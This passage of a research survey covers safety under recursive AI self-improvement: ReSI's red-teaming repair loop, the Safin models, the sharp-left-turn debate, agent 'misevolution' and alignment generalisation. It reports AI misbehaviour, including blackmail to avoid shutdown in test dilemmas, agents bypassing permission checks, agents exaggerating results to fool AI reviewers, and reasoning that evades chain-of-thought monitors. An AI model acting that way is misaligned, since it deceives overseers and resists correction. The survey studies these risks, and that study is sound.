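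- **A "safety wind tunnel"** tests both models under simulated attack, as engineers test an aircraft before it flies. One program attacks, another judges whether the response was safe, and the results become training material.
- **The outside world** supplies threats that nobody thought to simulate.

For example, the fast model would immediately let through an ordinary question about cooking, while the slow model would check a question about a medicine's lethal dose more carefully. If users found a way to get a harmful answer, the attacker in the wind tunnel would learn to imitate them. The fast model would get a quick patch, and the slow model would learn the more general lesson over time.

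Sun and colleagues also want their system to form its own goals, as long as these are safe, because they think such goals would keep its behaviour consistent in new situations. They admit that the goals might drift, a risk that some other designs avoid. Bengio's Scientist AI, for example, is meant to have no goals at all. Sun and colleagues propose to red-team goal formation along with everything else, which requires tests that can distinguish good goals from ones that only look good.

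### How ReSI improves a model

In October 2026 the laboratory published a working loop for part of this plan. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, start from a finished model and make it safer in rounds:

1. **Attack the current model.** Three automated red-teaming tools try to draw unsafe replies from it. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scores each reply from 1 to 5. The program keeps the attacks that drew a 5, which means that the model did exactly what a harmful request asked.
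2. **Try training recipes cheaply.** A recipe pairs one source of attacks with one training method. For each pair, the program briefly trains a copy of the model on 512 successful attacks. It then tests the copies on 128 requests that it has kept aside, and picks the best two recipes.
3. **Train fully.** The program repeats these two recipes with all the successful attacks from the chosen source. If the result is unsatisfactory, it can revise a recipe up to three times in each phase of training, for instance by adding harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.
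4. **Apply the gate.** The program rejects any model that fails one of three conditions. From the rest, it picks the one with the largest gain in safety, which becomes the current model for the next round.

The loop ends after three rounds, or earlier if no candidate passes the gate. GPT-4o also serves as the researcher, suggesting recipes and choosing among the permitted revisions.

The three conditions at the gate are:

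- attack success rate of the new model < that of the current model
- benign compliance of the new model ≥ that of the first model − 3 points
- instruction following of the new model ≥ that of the first model − 3 points.

Benign compliance is the share of harmless requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Without this condition, a model could pass the gate by refusing everything. The gate compares each model with the first one, so the total loss may not exceed three points, however many rounds there are. If it compared each model with the previous one, it would allow a loss of three points in every round, or 30 points over ten rounds.

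One round with Qwen3.6-27B, another Alibaba model, shows how the gate works. In the small trials, the best recipe cut the success rate of one difficult type of attack to 16%. After full training on four times as many examples, the rate was higher, at 26%, and the model's score for following instructions had fallen from the original 98% to 92%, so it failed the gate. The program then continued training that model with reinforcement learning. This version passed, with attack success down to 4% and instruction following back up to 96%.

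### What the loop achieved

Zheng and colleagues applied ReSI to four models. The most important test was X-Teaming, which measures whether a model stays safe in a multi-turn conversation with an attacker who adapts to its replies. ReSI had not used this kind of attack in training. The four models' average attack success rate fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. Among four leading models tested for comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna had the lowest rate, 56.69%.

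The table gives each model's scores before and after, in per cent. MMLU-Pro is a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Accepted rounds | X-Teaming attack success | Benign compliance | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 80.5 → 17.0 | 96.0 → 98.8 | 85.7 → 84.9 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 100 → 27.7 | 96.0 → 93.2 | 73.4 → 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 98.7 → 37.7 | 96.4 → 98.4 | 87.2 → 86.3 |
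| Safin-1 | 1 | 64.8 → 43.4 | 88.4 → 85.6 | 77.1 → 79.4 |

These improvements are large, and they came with little increase in refusals or loss of knowledge. They also bear on Gillen's argument that repeated repair removes only the faults testers can see, because the repairs helped against a kind of attack that the loop had never used. But that attack still took place in conversation, and Gillen is concerned with much bigger changes, such as an AI gaining real power and thinking about its own motives.

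It is less clear whether the rounds themselves produced the improvement. Zheng and colleagues report benchmark scores only for the first and last models, so the results don't show how much the later rounds added. Safin-1 had only one accepted round. On Qwen, MAGIC, an existing method that trains an attacker and a defender against each other, matched ReSI's 17.0% on X-Teaming, though the ReSI model answered more harmless requests (98.8% against 92.0%). On Ministral and DeepSeek, ReSI did far better than MAGIC on X-Teaming.

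For all four models, the loop stopped because no further candidate could pass the gate. At that point, attackers still succeeded against 17% to 43% of the X-Teaming targets. The loop seems to have reached the limit of what its fixed set of methods could do.

An attack counts as successful only if the reply scores 5, which makes every model in the comparison look safer. According to the judge's instructions, a reply that scores 4 contains "explicitly prohibited content", but the attack still counts as a failure. The true share of unsafe replies may therefore be higher, both before and after training. GPT-4o also judged both the training attacks and the final tests, so a model could have learned to avoid what GPT-4o detects.

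Zheng and colleagues also note that each result comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance, and that some tests used to help choose between candidates appear again in the final evaluation. This overlap affects the tests of benign compliance and instruction following, and H-CoT, which measures whether a model stays safe when an attacker interferes with its reasoning. It does not affect X-Teaming.

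The gate also relies on very small samples. It checks benign compliance on only 50 requests. If the first model answered 48 of them (96%), a candidate must answer at least 47 to stay within three percentage points. A candidate whose true rate had dropped to 90% would still pass about a quarter of the time, and the loop tries several candidates in each round. The error budgets that Wu and colleagues designed for such gates would address this but would require much more testing.

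### A memory for safety

ReSI changes how a model trains. With its Safin models, the laboratory has also tried to change how a model is built, so that later updates don't undo the model's safety.

*Safin-1* (2026) starts from a weakness of models that read a text by updating a running summary of it. New material can overwrite old. Safin-1 therefore saves a copy of the summary at regular intervals. At each word, the model can consult the saved copies that seem relevant, or none of them. The calculation in each layer is:

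output = *S* × *q* + π₁ × (*A*₁ × *q*) + π₂ × (*A*₂ × *q*) + …

Here *S* is the current summary, *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on are the saved summaries, and *q* is the model's query to them at this word. The weights π show how relevant each saved summary is. Together with a weight for "none of them", they add up to 1.

The same store can hold a "Safety State", a learned entry that does not come from any text. Developers create it by training on harmful requests with safe replies and harmless requests with helpful ones, while keeping the rest of the model frozen. When someone asks about explosives, the model might give the Safety State a weight of 0.6, an earlier passage 0.1 and "none" 0.3. For a question about gardening, it might give the Safety State almost no weight, so that safety affects the answer only where it is relevant.

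The memory system raised the average score on ten capability tests from 66.8% to 69.2% in a small model, and from 76.3% to 78.4% in a larger one. Adding the Safety State then cut the average attack success rate by 42.3% and 52.3% respectively. It also caused far fewer needless refusals than a standard add-on with the same training. One design therefore improved both capability and safety, though the gains came from two separate rounds of training. *Safin-1* describes the work as "only an initial architectural exploration".

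Developers can detach the Safety State without changing anything else. That makes it easy to replace with a better one, but anyone who has a copy of the model could also remove it.

### Experts that can be taken out

*Safin-1.5* (Zheng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps this memory and adds a way to remove dangerous knowledge. Developers usually try to make a model "unlearn" such knowledge by adjusting the whole network, but the knowledge tends to come back with further training. *Safin-1.5* instead moves it into parts that can be deleted.

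Like many large models, Safin-1.5 contains a great number of small networks called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each word. The method has five steps:

1. In each layer, find the 16 experts that respond most to hazardous material in biology and cybersecurity. Add copies of them to the existing 256, and weaken the originals.
2. Train on hazardous text so that, among the experts, only the copies learn from it. Train on ordinary text so that only the original experts learn, with the copies switched off.
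3. Delete the copies, and clean up any hazardous knowledge that remains. The result is the basis for a public model.
4. For each later update, put the copies back and train the complete model. Hazardous material in the new data then goes mainly to the copies.
5. Delete the copies again before release.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Safin-1 scored 82.6% in biology. Ordinary unlearning lowered the score to 56.9%, but more training of the usual kind raised it back to 81.7%. With removable experts, the score fell to 36.2% and rose only to 40.8% after the same training, so 90% of the reduction remained. When the researchers skipped the fourth step and trained the public model directly, the score rose to 64.0%. Using removable experts lowered the score on a general knowledge test by about two points.

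This is the programme's most direct evidence that a safety property can survive an update. Nothing else it has built has held up so well through later training in a controlled comparison. But some knowledge leaked back each time, with the biology score rising from 36.2% to 40.8% after ordinary training and then to 43.7% after ReSI. Such small leaks add up over many updates unless developers repeat the clean-up. These updates also included no deliberate attempt to reteach the knowledge. The developer still holds the complete model, which scores 82.8%, so that model's security matters as much as before.

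ReSI then trained the complete model but attacked and tested the public version. The table compares the outcome with Safin-1, in per cent:

| | Safin-1 | Safin-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| H-CoT attack success | 82.00 | 14.00 |
| X-Teaming attack success | 64.78 | 32.08 |
| HarmBench attack success | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Benign compliance | 88.40 | 86.80 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 77.10 | 76.80 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 85.58 | 87.06 |

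The training included neither H-CoT nor X-Teaming attacks, though H-CoT results again influenced the choice of the final version. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, successful attacks rose slightly, from one in 400 to five in 400, which could be chance.

Safin-1.5's weak point is benign compliance. It failed to answer 33 of 250 harmless requests in full, and its score of 86.8% was the lowest of the six models compared. The four leading models from other developers all scored at least 98.8%, and GPT-5.6-Luna answered every request. The test's requests are meant to look suspicious, so people with ordinary questions would meet fewer refusals.

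Most of the loss came from ReSI. With the removable experts, the model answered 95.2% of the harmless requests before ReSI. That rate then fell by 8.4 points, almost three times what ReSI's usual limit allows. The model after ReSI would be within that limit only if compared with the original Safin-1. If the project used the usual limit and took the model before ReSI as its baseline, the gate's sample was too small to detect a real decline.

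It is also hard to tell which part of the design produced these results. The researchers tested the removable experts separately, but not the safety memory. A3, a training method published on Anthropic's research blog, reduced the success rate of H-CoT attacks to the same 14% from the same starting point. The model trained with A3 refused slightly more harmless requests and followed instructions much less well, but it performed better on knowledge.

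Safin-1.5 can also construct formal proofs. A language model translates a problem into logic, and a separate program searches for a proof. If the premises and the question are worded differently, the language model may supply a link between them. In one example, the premises imply that Harry is "smarter" and the question is whether he is "smarter than before", so the language model decides whether the first implies the second. The system scored 91.8% on four tests of logical reasoning, behind only Claude Opus 5. *Safin-1.5* suggests that such proofs could one day support judgements about safety, but so far the system uses them only for logic problems. A proof about safety would also depend on the language model's links, so it would be no more reliable than they are.

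### Up the chart instead of along the diagonal

ReSI's gate requires safety to improve in every round but doesn't require capability to improve. Across the four models in the first study, the average general-knowledge score went from 80.9% to 80.2%, while the success rate of X-Teaming attacks fell by almost 55 percentage points. On the laboratory's own chart, with safety on the vertical axis and capability on the horizontal, these models moved almost straight up. SafeWork-R1 improved in both, but in a single training run.

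Safety and capability could still rise in turn if a company made its model more capable, used ReSI to make it safer, and then repeated both steps. Zheng and colleagues have something like this in mind, since they want every new version of a model to go through the process. Safety would then keep pace with capability on average, as long as each gain in safety was as large as the gain in capability before it.

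Nobody in the programme has yet tested repeatedly alternating capability increases with safety repairs, though *Safin-1.5* names longer chains of updates as future work. The main question is whether the safety gains would last through the next increase in capability, and the laboratory's experience with SafeWork-R1 suggests that some would not. A useful experiment would alternate the two steps five or ten times, and after each step repeat all the earlier attacks and add some new ones. Each cycle would also include a dangerous interval, when the model is more capable but not yet repaired. Developers would have to keep the model away from users, and perhaps from their own research systems, until the repair was complete.

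Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the loop is also recursive only in a limited sense. The model and the attacks that succeed against it change from round to round, but the search procedure, the gate and the AI researcher stay the same. This has a safety advantage, because the model cannot influence how it is repaired. But it also means that the results provide little evidence about an AI that redesigns its own method of improvement. Zheng and colleagues want to let the loop revise its repair methods next. The gate would then have to remain beyond the system's control, for the same reasons as in any other self-improving system.

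The programme's safety tests mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. That matters because people do try to misuse AI, but the tests touch on only two of the programme's five original red lines, weapons and cyberattacks. They do not measure whether a model deceives its developers, seeks power or tries to improve itself without permission. A model could refuse every harmful request and still cheat in its own training, or hide a fault in the successor it was helping to build. Higher safety scores might also reflect only higher capability.

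Developers could extend ReSI to cover some of these dangers, since they can add new kinds of attack to it at any time, but they would first need a judge that can recognise those dangers. GPT-4o can usually tell from a single reply whether a model has given someone forbidden instructions. To recognise deception, a judge would often have to know what the model believed, which the reply alone may not reveal.

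## Does capability outrun safety as systems improve?

Some alignment researchers predict that even real gains in safety will disappear once AI becomes capable enough. Nate Soares of MIRI calls this moment the "sharp left turn". If he is right, a chain of successors could pass every safety check for many steps and then fail in a single step, with little warning.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) expects that some AI will eventually generalise far beyond its training and master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, even though nobody trained it for its most impressive feats. Soares expects its good behaviour to be shallow and not to generalise in the same way.

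He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in video games and simulations. The AI follows instructions in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, avoids stripping the landscape in Minecraft, and answers moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI takes the sharp left turn. The habits of clear thinking it learned in training still work in its new situation, but it stops being willing to be shut down and begins to deceive its operators when that is useful.

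In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that an AI gets feedback on its beliefs that it doesn't get on its goals: "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back". For example, an AI that is wrong about the strength of steel will design a bridge that falls down, and it can learn from the failure. But if an AI designs sound bridges only because its makers reward it for them, its bridges stand up just as well as those of an AI that wants people to cross safely, so nothing corrects its goal. Soares adds that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think, because accurate thinking helps with almost any task. No comparable force pushes the AI towards the goals its makers prefer.

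Capability may also undermine alignment directly. A more capable AI is more likely to notice that being switched off would interfere with almost any goal, and to treat its trained habit of accepting shutdown as a mistake.

Both writers rely on the example of human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it did so by giving them a taste for food and sex. When people became intelligent enough to understand genes, they still wanted food and sex for their own sake, and they invented contraception.

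Soares thinks recursive self-improvement is only one way the turn could happen, since people overtook the other animals without redesigning their own brains. He also expects AI to do better on alignment tests before the turn, so good results now would not change his mind. He admits this is inconvenient, because people who doubt the prediction may keep doubting it until it is too late. It also means the evidence in the rest of this debate can support his view only indirectly.

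### Why the turn might not come

Human evolution may be a poor guide to AI. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human capability rose sharply for a reason that does not apply to machines. A brain learns throughout its life, but before culture nearly all of that learning was lost at death. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one small change per generation. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. Culture therefore let humans keep learning that had previously been wasted. AI developers have no similar source of wasted learning to draw on, because they already use most of their computing power to train one large model directly.

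Pope accepts that AI could still advance very quickly if it did AI research or sought out its own training data, but he expects alignment methods to keep working. As evidence, he lists eight alignment methods, such as training on human feedback, and eleven recent capability advances, such as cheaper ways to train, and sees no method and advance that would interfere badly with each other. This is a good reason to think developers can reapply their methods to a better model, but a weaker reason to think a model's good behaviour would survive a change it made to itself if nobody repeated the training.

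Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, reverses Soares's claim. He argues that judging an outcome is much easier than bringing it about. Young children, for example, know what they want long before they can get it. In AI training, the reward model, which scores a model's answers, is often just a small addition to a large language model. It can be small because the language model has already learned much about human values from what people write. An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can also usually stay safe by assuming it is bad.

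These points show that a capable AI would understand what people value. Soares never denied this, but he doubts that the AI would care. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* bases the objection on how neural networks learn. Training favours simple solutions, which helps intelligent behaviour carry over to new situations more than it helps behaviour in line with human values. Millidge himself says he does not fully understand how to instil values in an AI, and he warns that an AI could find and exploit a reward model's errors if it optimises hard against that model.

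Models seem to care about instructions in a practical sense, since they follow them in situations far from their training. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, points out that models trained to follow instructions on a narrow task, such as answering questions in English, also follow them in programming and in other languages. It adds that most people still want children, so human goals still partly match what evolution selected for. Capability could also increase in stages. An AI that people trust with 12-month research tasks might train a successor for 24-month tasks, for instance by giving it forecasting problems from the past with the answers hidden. One reader replied that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. Such cheating is fairly easy to catch, but nobody has an equally simple way to check whether a change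 to an AI makes it more likely to follow instructions.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, suggests that the two sides disagree because they have different amounts of supervision in mind. He describes a kind of learning that consists of producing new ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. People went from stone tools to nuclear weapons this way, with roughly the same brains as 100,000 years ago. Each discovery gave them options nobody had foreseen, and so created its own distribution shift.

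If people take part in every round of this learning, they can give feedback on each new option, and the optimists may well be right. If an AI goes through many rounds alone, it has to apply its existing motives to options that its makers never considered. A reader objected that progress has been gradual, and that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, methods that work on one should work on the next. Byrnes replied that people made those improvements by adding data and building larger models, so they do not show what will happen when AI learns by itself.

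In early 2025, Byrnes thought no public model combined the three ingredients to any significant degree. Agents that save their own memories and tools at least do some of the accumulating, and researchers have since measured how their safety changes.

### Agents that lose their caution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested four ways an agent can change itself: training on data it produces, saving memories, collecting tools, and rearranging the steps it follows. They found harmful changes, which they call "misevolution", in all four cases.

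The models that trained themselves used Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. All of them became less safe, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. The researchers repeated the process for 200 training steps, tested safety after every ten, and found that it declined gradually. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Another agent, which operates a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it used to avoid.

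In the memory experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and wrote down the strategies that had worked. In the workflow experiment, a program tried 20 rounds of changes to the steps that an agent followed and kept the version that performed best on coding tasks. The researchers then asked both agents to write harmful software. They also tried a simple remedy, which was an instruction to treat memories only as a reference, or to pay attention to safety when choosing between answers. The results, in per cent, were:

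| | Before | After | After, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Memory:** requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| **Memory:** attack success rate | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| **Workflow:** requests refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| **Workflow:** attack success rate | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

The new workflow, which produced three answers and picked one, looked harmless, but it tended to pick the most detailed answer. In one case, it passed over a program that only printed messages and chose one that communicated with an attacker's server.

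Memories can also mislead an agent that has no harmful instructions. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of which past actions had earned good ratings. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, repeated actions that had scored well but were bad for the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. None of the models behaved this way without the memories. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, despite being one of the most capable. These rates show how easily a misleading record can sway a model, but not how often real records mislead, because the researchers wrote most of the records for this purpose.

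They also let one customer service agent build up its own memories over 100 simulated conversations. It was stable for the first 50. Then it gave a refund to a customer who had no good claim to one, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. By the 60th conversation its safety had collapsed. Developers who expected a slow decline, as in the self-training models, could easily have missed this sudden drop between tests.

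The study's results on tools show a danger, but they cannot show a decline because there is no earlier score to compare. In each of 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could make a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it in a second task where security mattered. Across eight models, the second task went wrong in 65.5% of cases on average. The researchers also hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most careful model refused 7.3% of the time, or 69% when the researchers told it to check for safety first.

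All these processes accepted changes based on performance, without first checking safety. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that safety rises automatically as an agent improves. They do not show that safety must fall, since a gate like ReSI's, which tests safety in every round, would probably have rejected many of these changes.

### Does alignment training carry over?

Companies train their models to behave well, but that training may not carry over to every situation. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the problem in Claude 4 mainly to a gap in its training. Nearly all the safety examples were ordinary conversations, whereas the dilemmas gave the model tools and a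 job to do.

The obvious remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well. It worked badly at first, and the details of the examples turned out to matter a great deal:

- **Good behaviour only.** About 10,000 examples reduced the rate of harmful behaviour from 22% to 15%.
- **Good behaviour with reasons.** When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%.
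- **Advice to people.** In these examples a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. They achieved the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text. But when the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

The model that learned from giving advice also did best on a broader test of its behaviour. This matters more than the low rate itself, because training on near copies of a test can stop the behaviour the test detects without removing its cause. This seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. After training on artificial dilemmas, it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

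Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one experiment, this training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI has found a similar effect with a different method. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with training on conversations, which rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. Compared with a model given the same amount of training without these conversations, it did better on 44 of 53 tests from other sources, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically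 significant. When all the conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating at programming. Models with this training were also harder to corrupt with harmful prompts or further training.

Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports on a model trained on documents about AIs behaving well or badly. Documents about bad behaviour made the model worse on closely related tests, but the effect tended to vanish once the model had learned to reason. On more realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference. This conflicts with Anthropic's result, perhaps because the documents or the later training differed. Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly,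 and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The successes are still important because they show that developers can teach something broader than a list of right answers. But these experiments tested whether training carried over to new subjects and new kinds of task at about the same level of capability, while Soares's prediction concerns a large rise in capability. To test even a modest version of it, researchers would have to align a model, make it much more capable without further safety training, and then measure how much of the alignment remained.

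### What rising safety scores measure

Developers could also compare many models to see whether the more capable ones are safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues did this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined each model's results on several general tests into one capability score, then calculated how closely results on various safety tests correlated with that score across models. Scores on many of the safety tests rose with general capability.

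A made-up example with five models shows how such a calculation works. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's rank on capability and its rank on safety. Suppose that the models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on a safety test. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9, and the test tells developers little that they did not know from the capability score. If the ranks on another safety test are 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, the squared differences add up to 14 and ρ is only 0.3.

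A high correlation can support the hope that safety and capability will grow together, since it means that more capable models also do better on the safety test. But the test may just be measuring capability. For instance, a model that knows more facts will make fewer false statements, and so look more truthful without being any more honest. A company could then present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which is what the paper's title refers to. If the correlation is low, the test probably measures something separate from capability, but developers can't expect scores on it to improve just because their models become more capable.

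Even a real link between capability and safety would not show that capability causes safety, because newer models usually have more safety training. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores for beneficial traits rose steadily across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5 and then to GPT-5.5, although openness to correction remained one of the weaker traits. Over the same period, the models became more capable and OpenAI gained experience with alignment, so either could have contributed to the rise.

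The same study offers indirect evidence that capability does not drive scores on most alignment tests. Across OpenAI's models, the average correlation between alignment tests was only 0.107. If every test had the same correlation *r* with capability, and the tests had nothing else in common, two tests would correlate at about *r*². That gives an *r* of about 0.33, a weak correlation. The estimate is rough, since scores on some tests may rise with capability while others fall, and the models all come from one company.

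Researchers disagree about how well aligned today's models are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger (2025) says he thinks most of them are "pretty well aligned", though he remains very worried about future ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents that exaggerate what they have achieved. Their reports sometimes convince an AI reviewer that unfinished work is complete, occasionally even when the reviewer has been told to look for that kind of cheating. Both impressions could be accurate, because a model may behave well in conversation and badly on long tasks that are hard to check, such as work on a successor.

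### When the process of improvement changes too

An unsafe act matters more if it affects later behavior. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that bypass a permission check. One does it once and keeps no record of it. The other saves the trick as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it, and uses it again. A later model trained on this agent's work may learn the trick too.

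Gong and colleagues distinguish three kinds of improvement. In local improvement, a system revises its work during one task but keeps no changes afterwards. In persistent adaptation, it carries a change into later tasks. In recursive development, it changes how future updates are produced, judged or accepted. The experiments by Kutasov and Jagadeesh involved ordinary updates that people designed. The agents that Shao and colleagues studied mostly show persistent adaptation, since they changed their memories or models but not the procedure for making changes. There is much less evidence about recursive development.

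They list six ways in which safety can deteriorate over a series of updates:

- **Intent drift.** The system's priorities shift, for example from reliable research to publishable results.
- **Error accumulation.** Later updates build on earlier mistakes.
- **Contaminated experience.** False or harmful information enters the material that the system keeps, such as a memory of a permission that nobody gave.
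- **Erosion of safety properties.** The system gets better at its tasks while a safeguard, such as refusing dangerous requests, gets weaker.
- **Distorted selection.** The judge of new updates is biased, or its standards change.
- **Inheritance.** Unsafe tendencies pass to successors or to other systems.

Any model in continued training can suffer from the first four. The last two become much more serious when AI judges the updates and builds the successors. If reviewers like those Redwood Research describes decided which successor to accept, they would favour those that are good at writing persuasive reports. Those successors might then review the next generation. The utility-learning tension adds another danger, because a system that edits its own learning rule may respond less and less to corrections.

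Greater capability can weaken a safeguard even when nobody has changed it, as has happened with monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor in this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity. These would have to improve at least as fast as written reasoning becomes less informative.

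Testing only the newest version would miss many of these problems. Gong and colleagues recommend testing each state of the system, each accepted update, the whole series of updates, and any successor or other system that inherits something from it. Testing the whole series can reveal a decline too slow to notice in any one update. For an agent that saves its own skills, developers might check its refusals after every update, compare them with those of the original agent, and test any model that trained on its work.

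The source of a fault can be hard to trace. Two successors may share a fault because they inherited it from the same parent or because they learned it separately from similar data. Inspecting the data may not show which, because experiments have shown that a model can pass on a trait through data that show no obvious sign of it. Deleting the source may not help if later systems have already learned from it. To undo the damage, developers would have to return to a version from before the fault appeared, which they can do only if they have kept that version and a record of what each later system learned from.

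## Would people and companies keep safety level with capability?

Keeping old versions, recording what each system learned from and testing every update take time and money. A company that builds self-improving AI has to choose to do these things, even if its rivals don't. Some proposals therefore depend more on who takes part in building the AI and what they have promised than on how the AI works.

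### Research that people and AI do together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that developers should build AI to do research with people instead of trying to remove people from AI research. They call this approach co-improvement. People build the first system and then work with it on the next. As the AI gains new abilities, the people gain knowledge and skill from the collaboration.

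Current models help with research mainly because developers have made them more capable in general. Weston and Foerster point out that models got better at coding when developers worked on coding directly, and they expect the same of collaboration. Developers would write benchmarks for it, then look for training data and methods that raise the scores. The skills would cover most of the work of an AI researcher:

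- **Choosing problems.** People and AI look for failures in current systems, go through earlier work and agree on goals.
- **Building benchmarks.** They decide what a solution has to achieve, then write tests for it and refine them.
- **Inventing methods.** They suggest new algorithms, model designs and training data.
- **Running experiments.** They plan and carry out tests, and the AI helps to analyse large numbers of individual failures.
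- **Safety.** They develop safety methods together, along with the values that the AI should follow.
- **Group work.** The AI collects the views of several people, organises their debate and looks for points of agreement.

Weston and Foerster do not provide the benchmarks. One could give researchers and a model a flawed plan for an experiment, then count how many flaws each finds alone and how many they find together. The model would be a good collaborator only if they found more flaws together than either found alone.

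### Is it faster, and is it safer?

Weston and Foerster support the claim of speed with examples of earlier advances. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition, depended on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures. Later advances also combined new data with new methods, and researchers hit many dead ends before finding each combination. AI that is good at research should help find the next one faster.

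This is a good reason to expect people with AI to be faster than people without it. But the claim is that people with AI are faster than AI alone, and Weston and Foerster only expect this to be true. They think AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself fully, and that people and AI are currently good at different things.

Some later evidence supports them. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design, run and interpret their own experiments, and the people who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but little else. They made poor use of feedback and kept going when an approach had obviously failed. Salvaggio suspects that copies of one model, left alone, will keep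 returning to the same ideas.

People could contribute judgement, such as knowing when to drop an idea. But agents have done much better on problems with a clear score. The agents Wen and colleagues tested far outperformed two human researchers, and Chen and colleagues found that starting from human ideas made no difference. Co-improvement is probably slower when a program can score the work and faster when it can't.

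Weston and Foerster's case for safety also rests on arguments rather than experiments. They argue that people who take part at every step can see more of what is happening and change its direction, whereas an autonomous system might work towards a definition of progress that leaves out what people need. Collaboration might also lead to better safety methods. For instance, an AI with a superhuman grasp of machine learning theory might help people build AI that is provably safe.

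But people can take part without having much control. Conitzer gives the example of a judge who is deciding whether to grant bail and learns that an AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". Even experienced judges tend to defer to such systems, although the systems are fairly simple and the decision is familiar. A researcher would find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI about the design of its successor.

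Researchers could test both claims together by giving the same questions to people, agents and mixed teams, and planting some unsafe shortcuts in the material. They would then see which group finished first and which noticed the shortcuts.

### When people become the slow step

Even if mixed teams are faster today, people may slow the work down once AI improves. Suppose that a project takes people 100 days, and that they spend 10 of those days on judgements, such as what to try next and whether to trust a result. AI takes over the other 90 days of work and does it faster. The table shows how many days the project then needs, with and without people:

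| AI's speed compared with people | People make the judgements | AI makes them too | Speed-up from removing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 55 | 50 | 1.1 times |
| 10 times | 19 | 10 | 1.9 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 | 1 | 10.9 times |

At first, a company loses little by keeping people involved. Once AI is 100 times as fast, the company takes nearly 11 times as long as a rival that has removed people, if the AI's judgements are good enough.

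AI could also help people judge faster. To finish the project in the last row within two days, people would have to make ten days' worth of judgements in 1.1 days. They could do this by checking only a sample of the decisions, but then they would no longer take part in every step.

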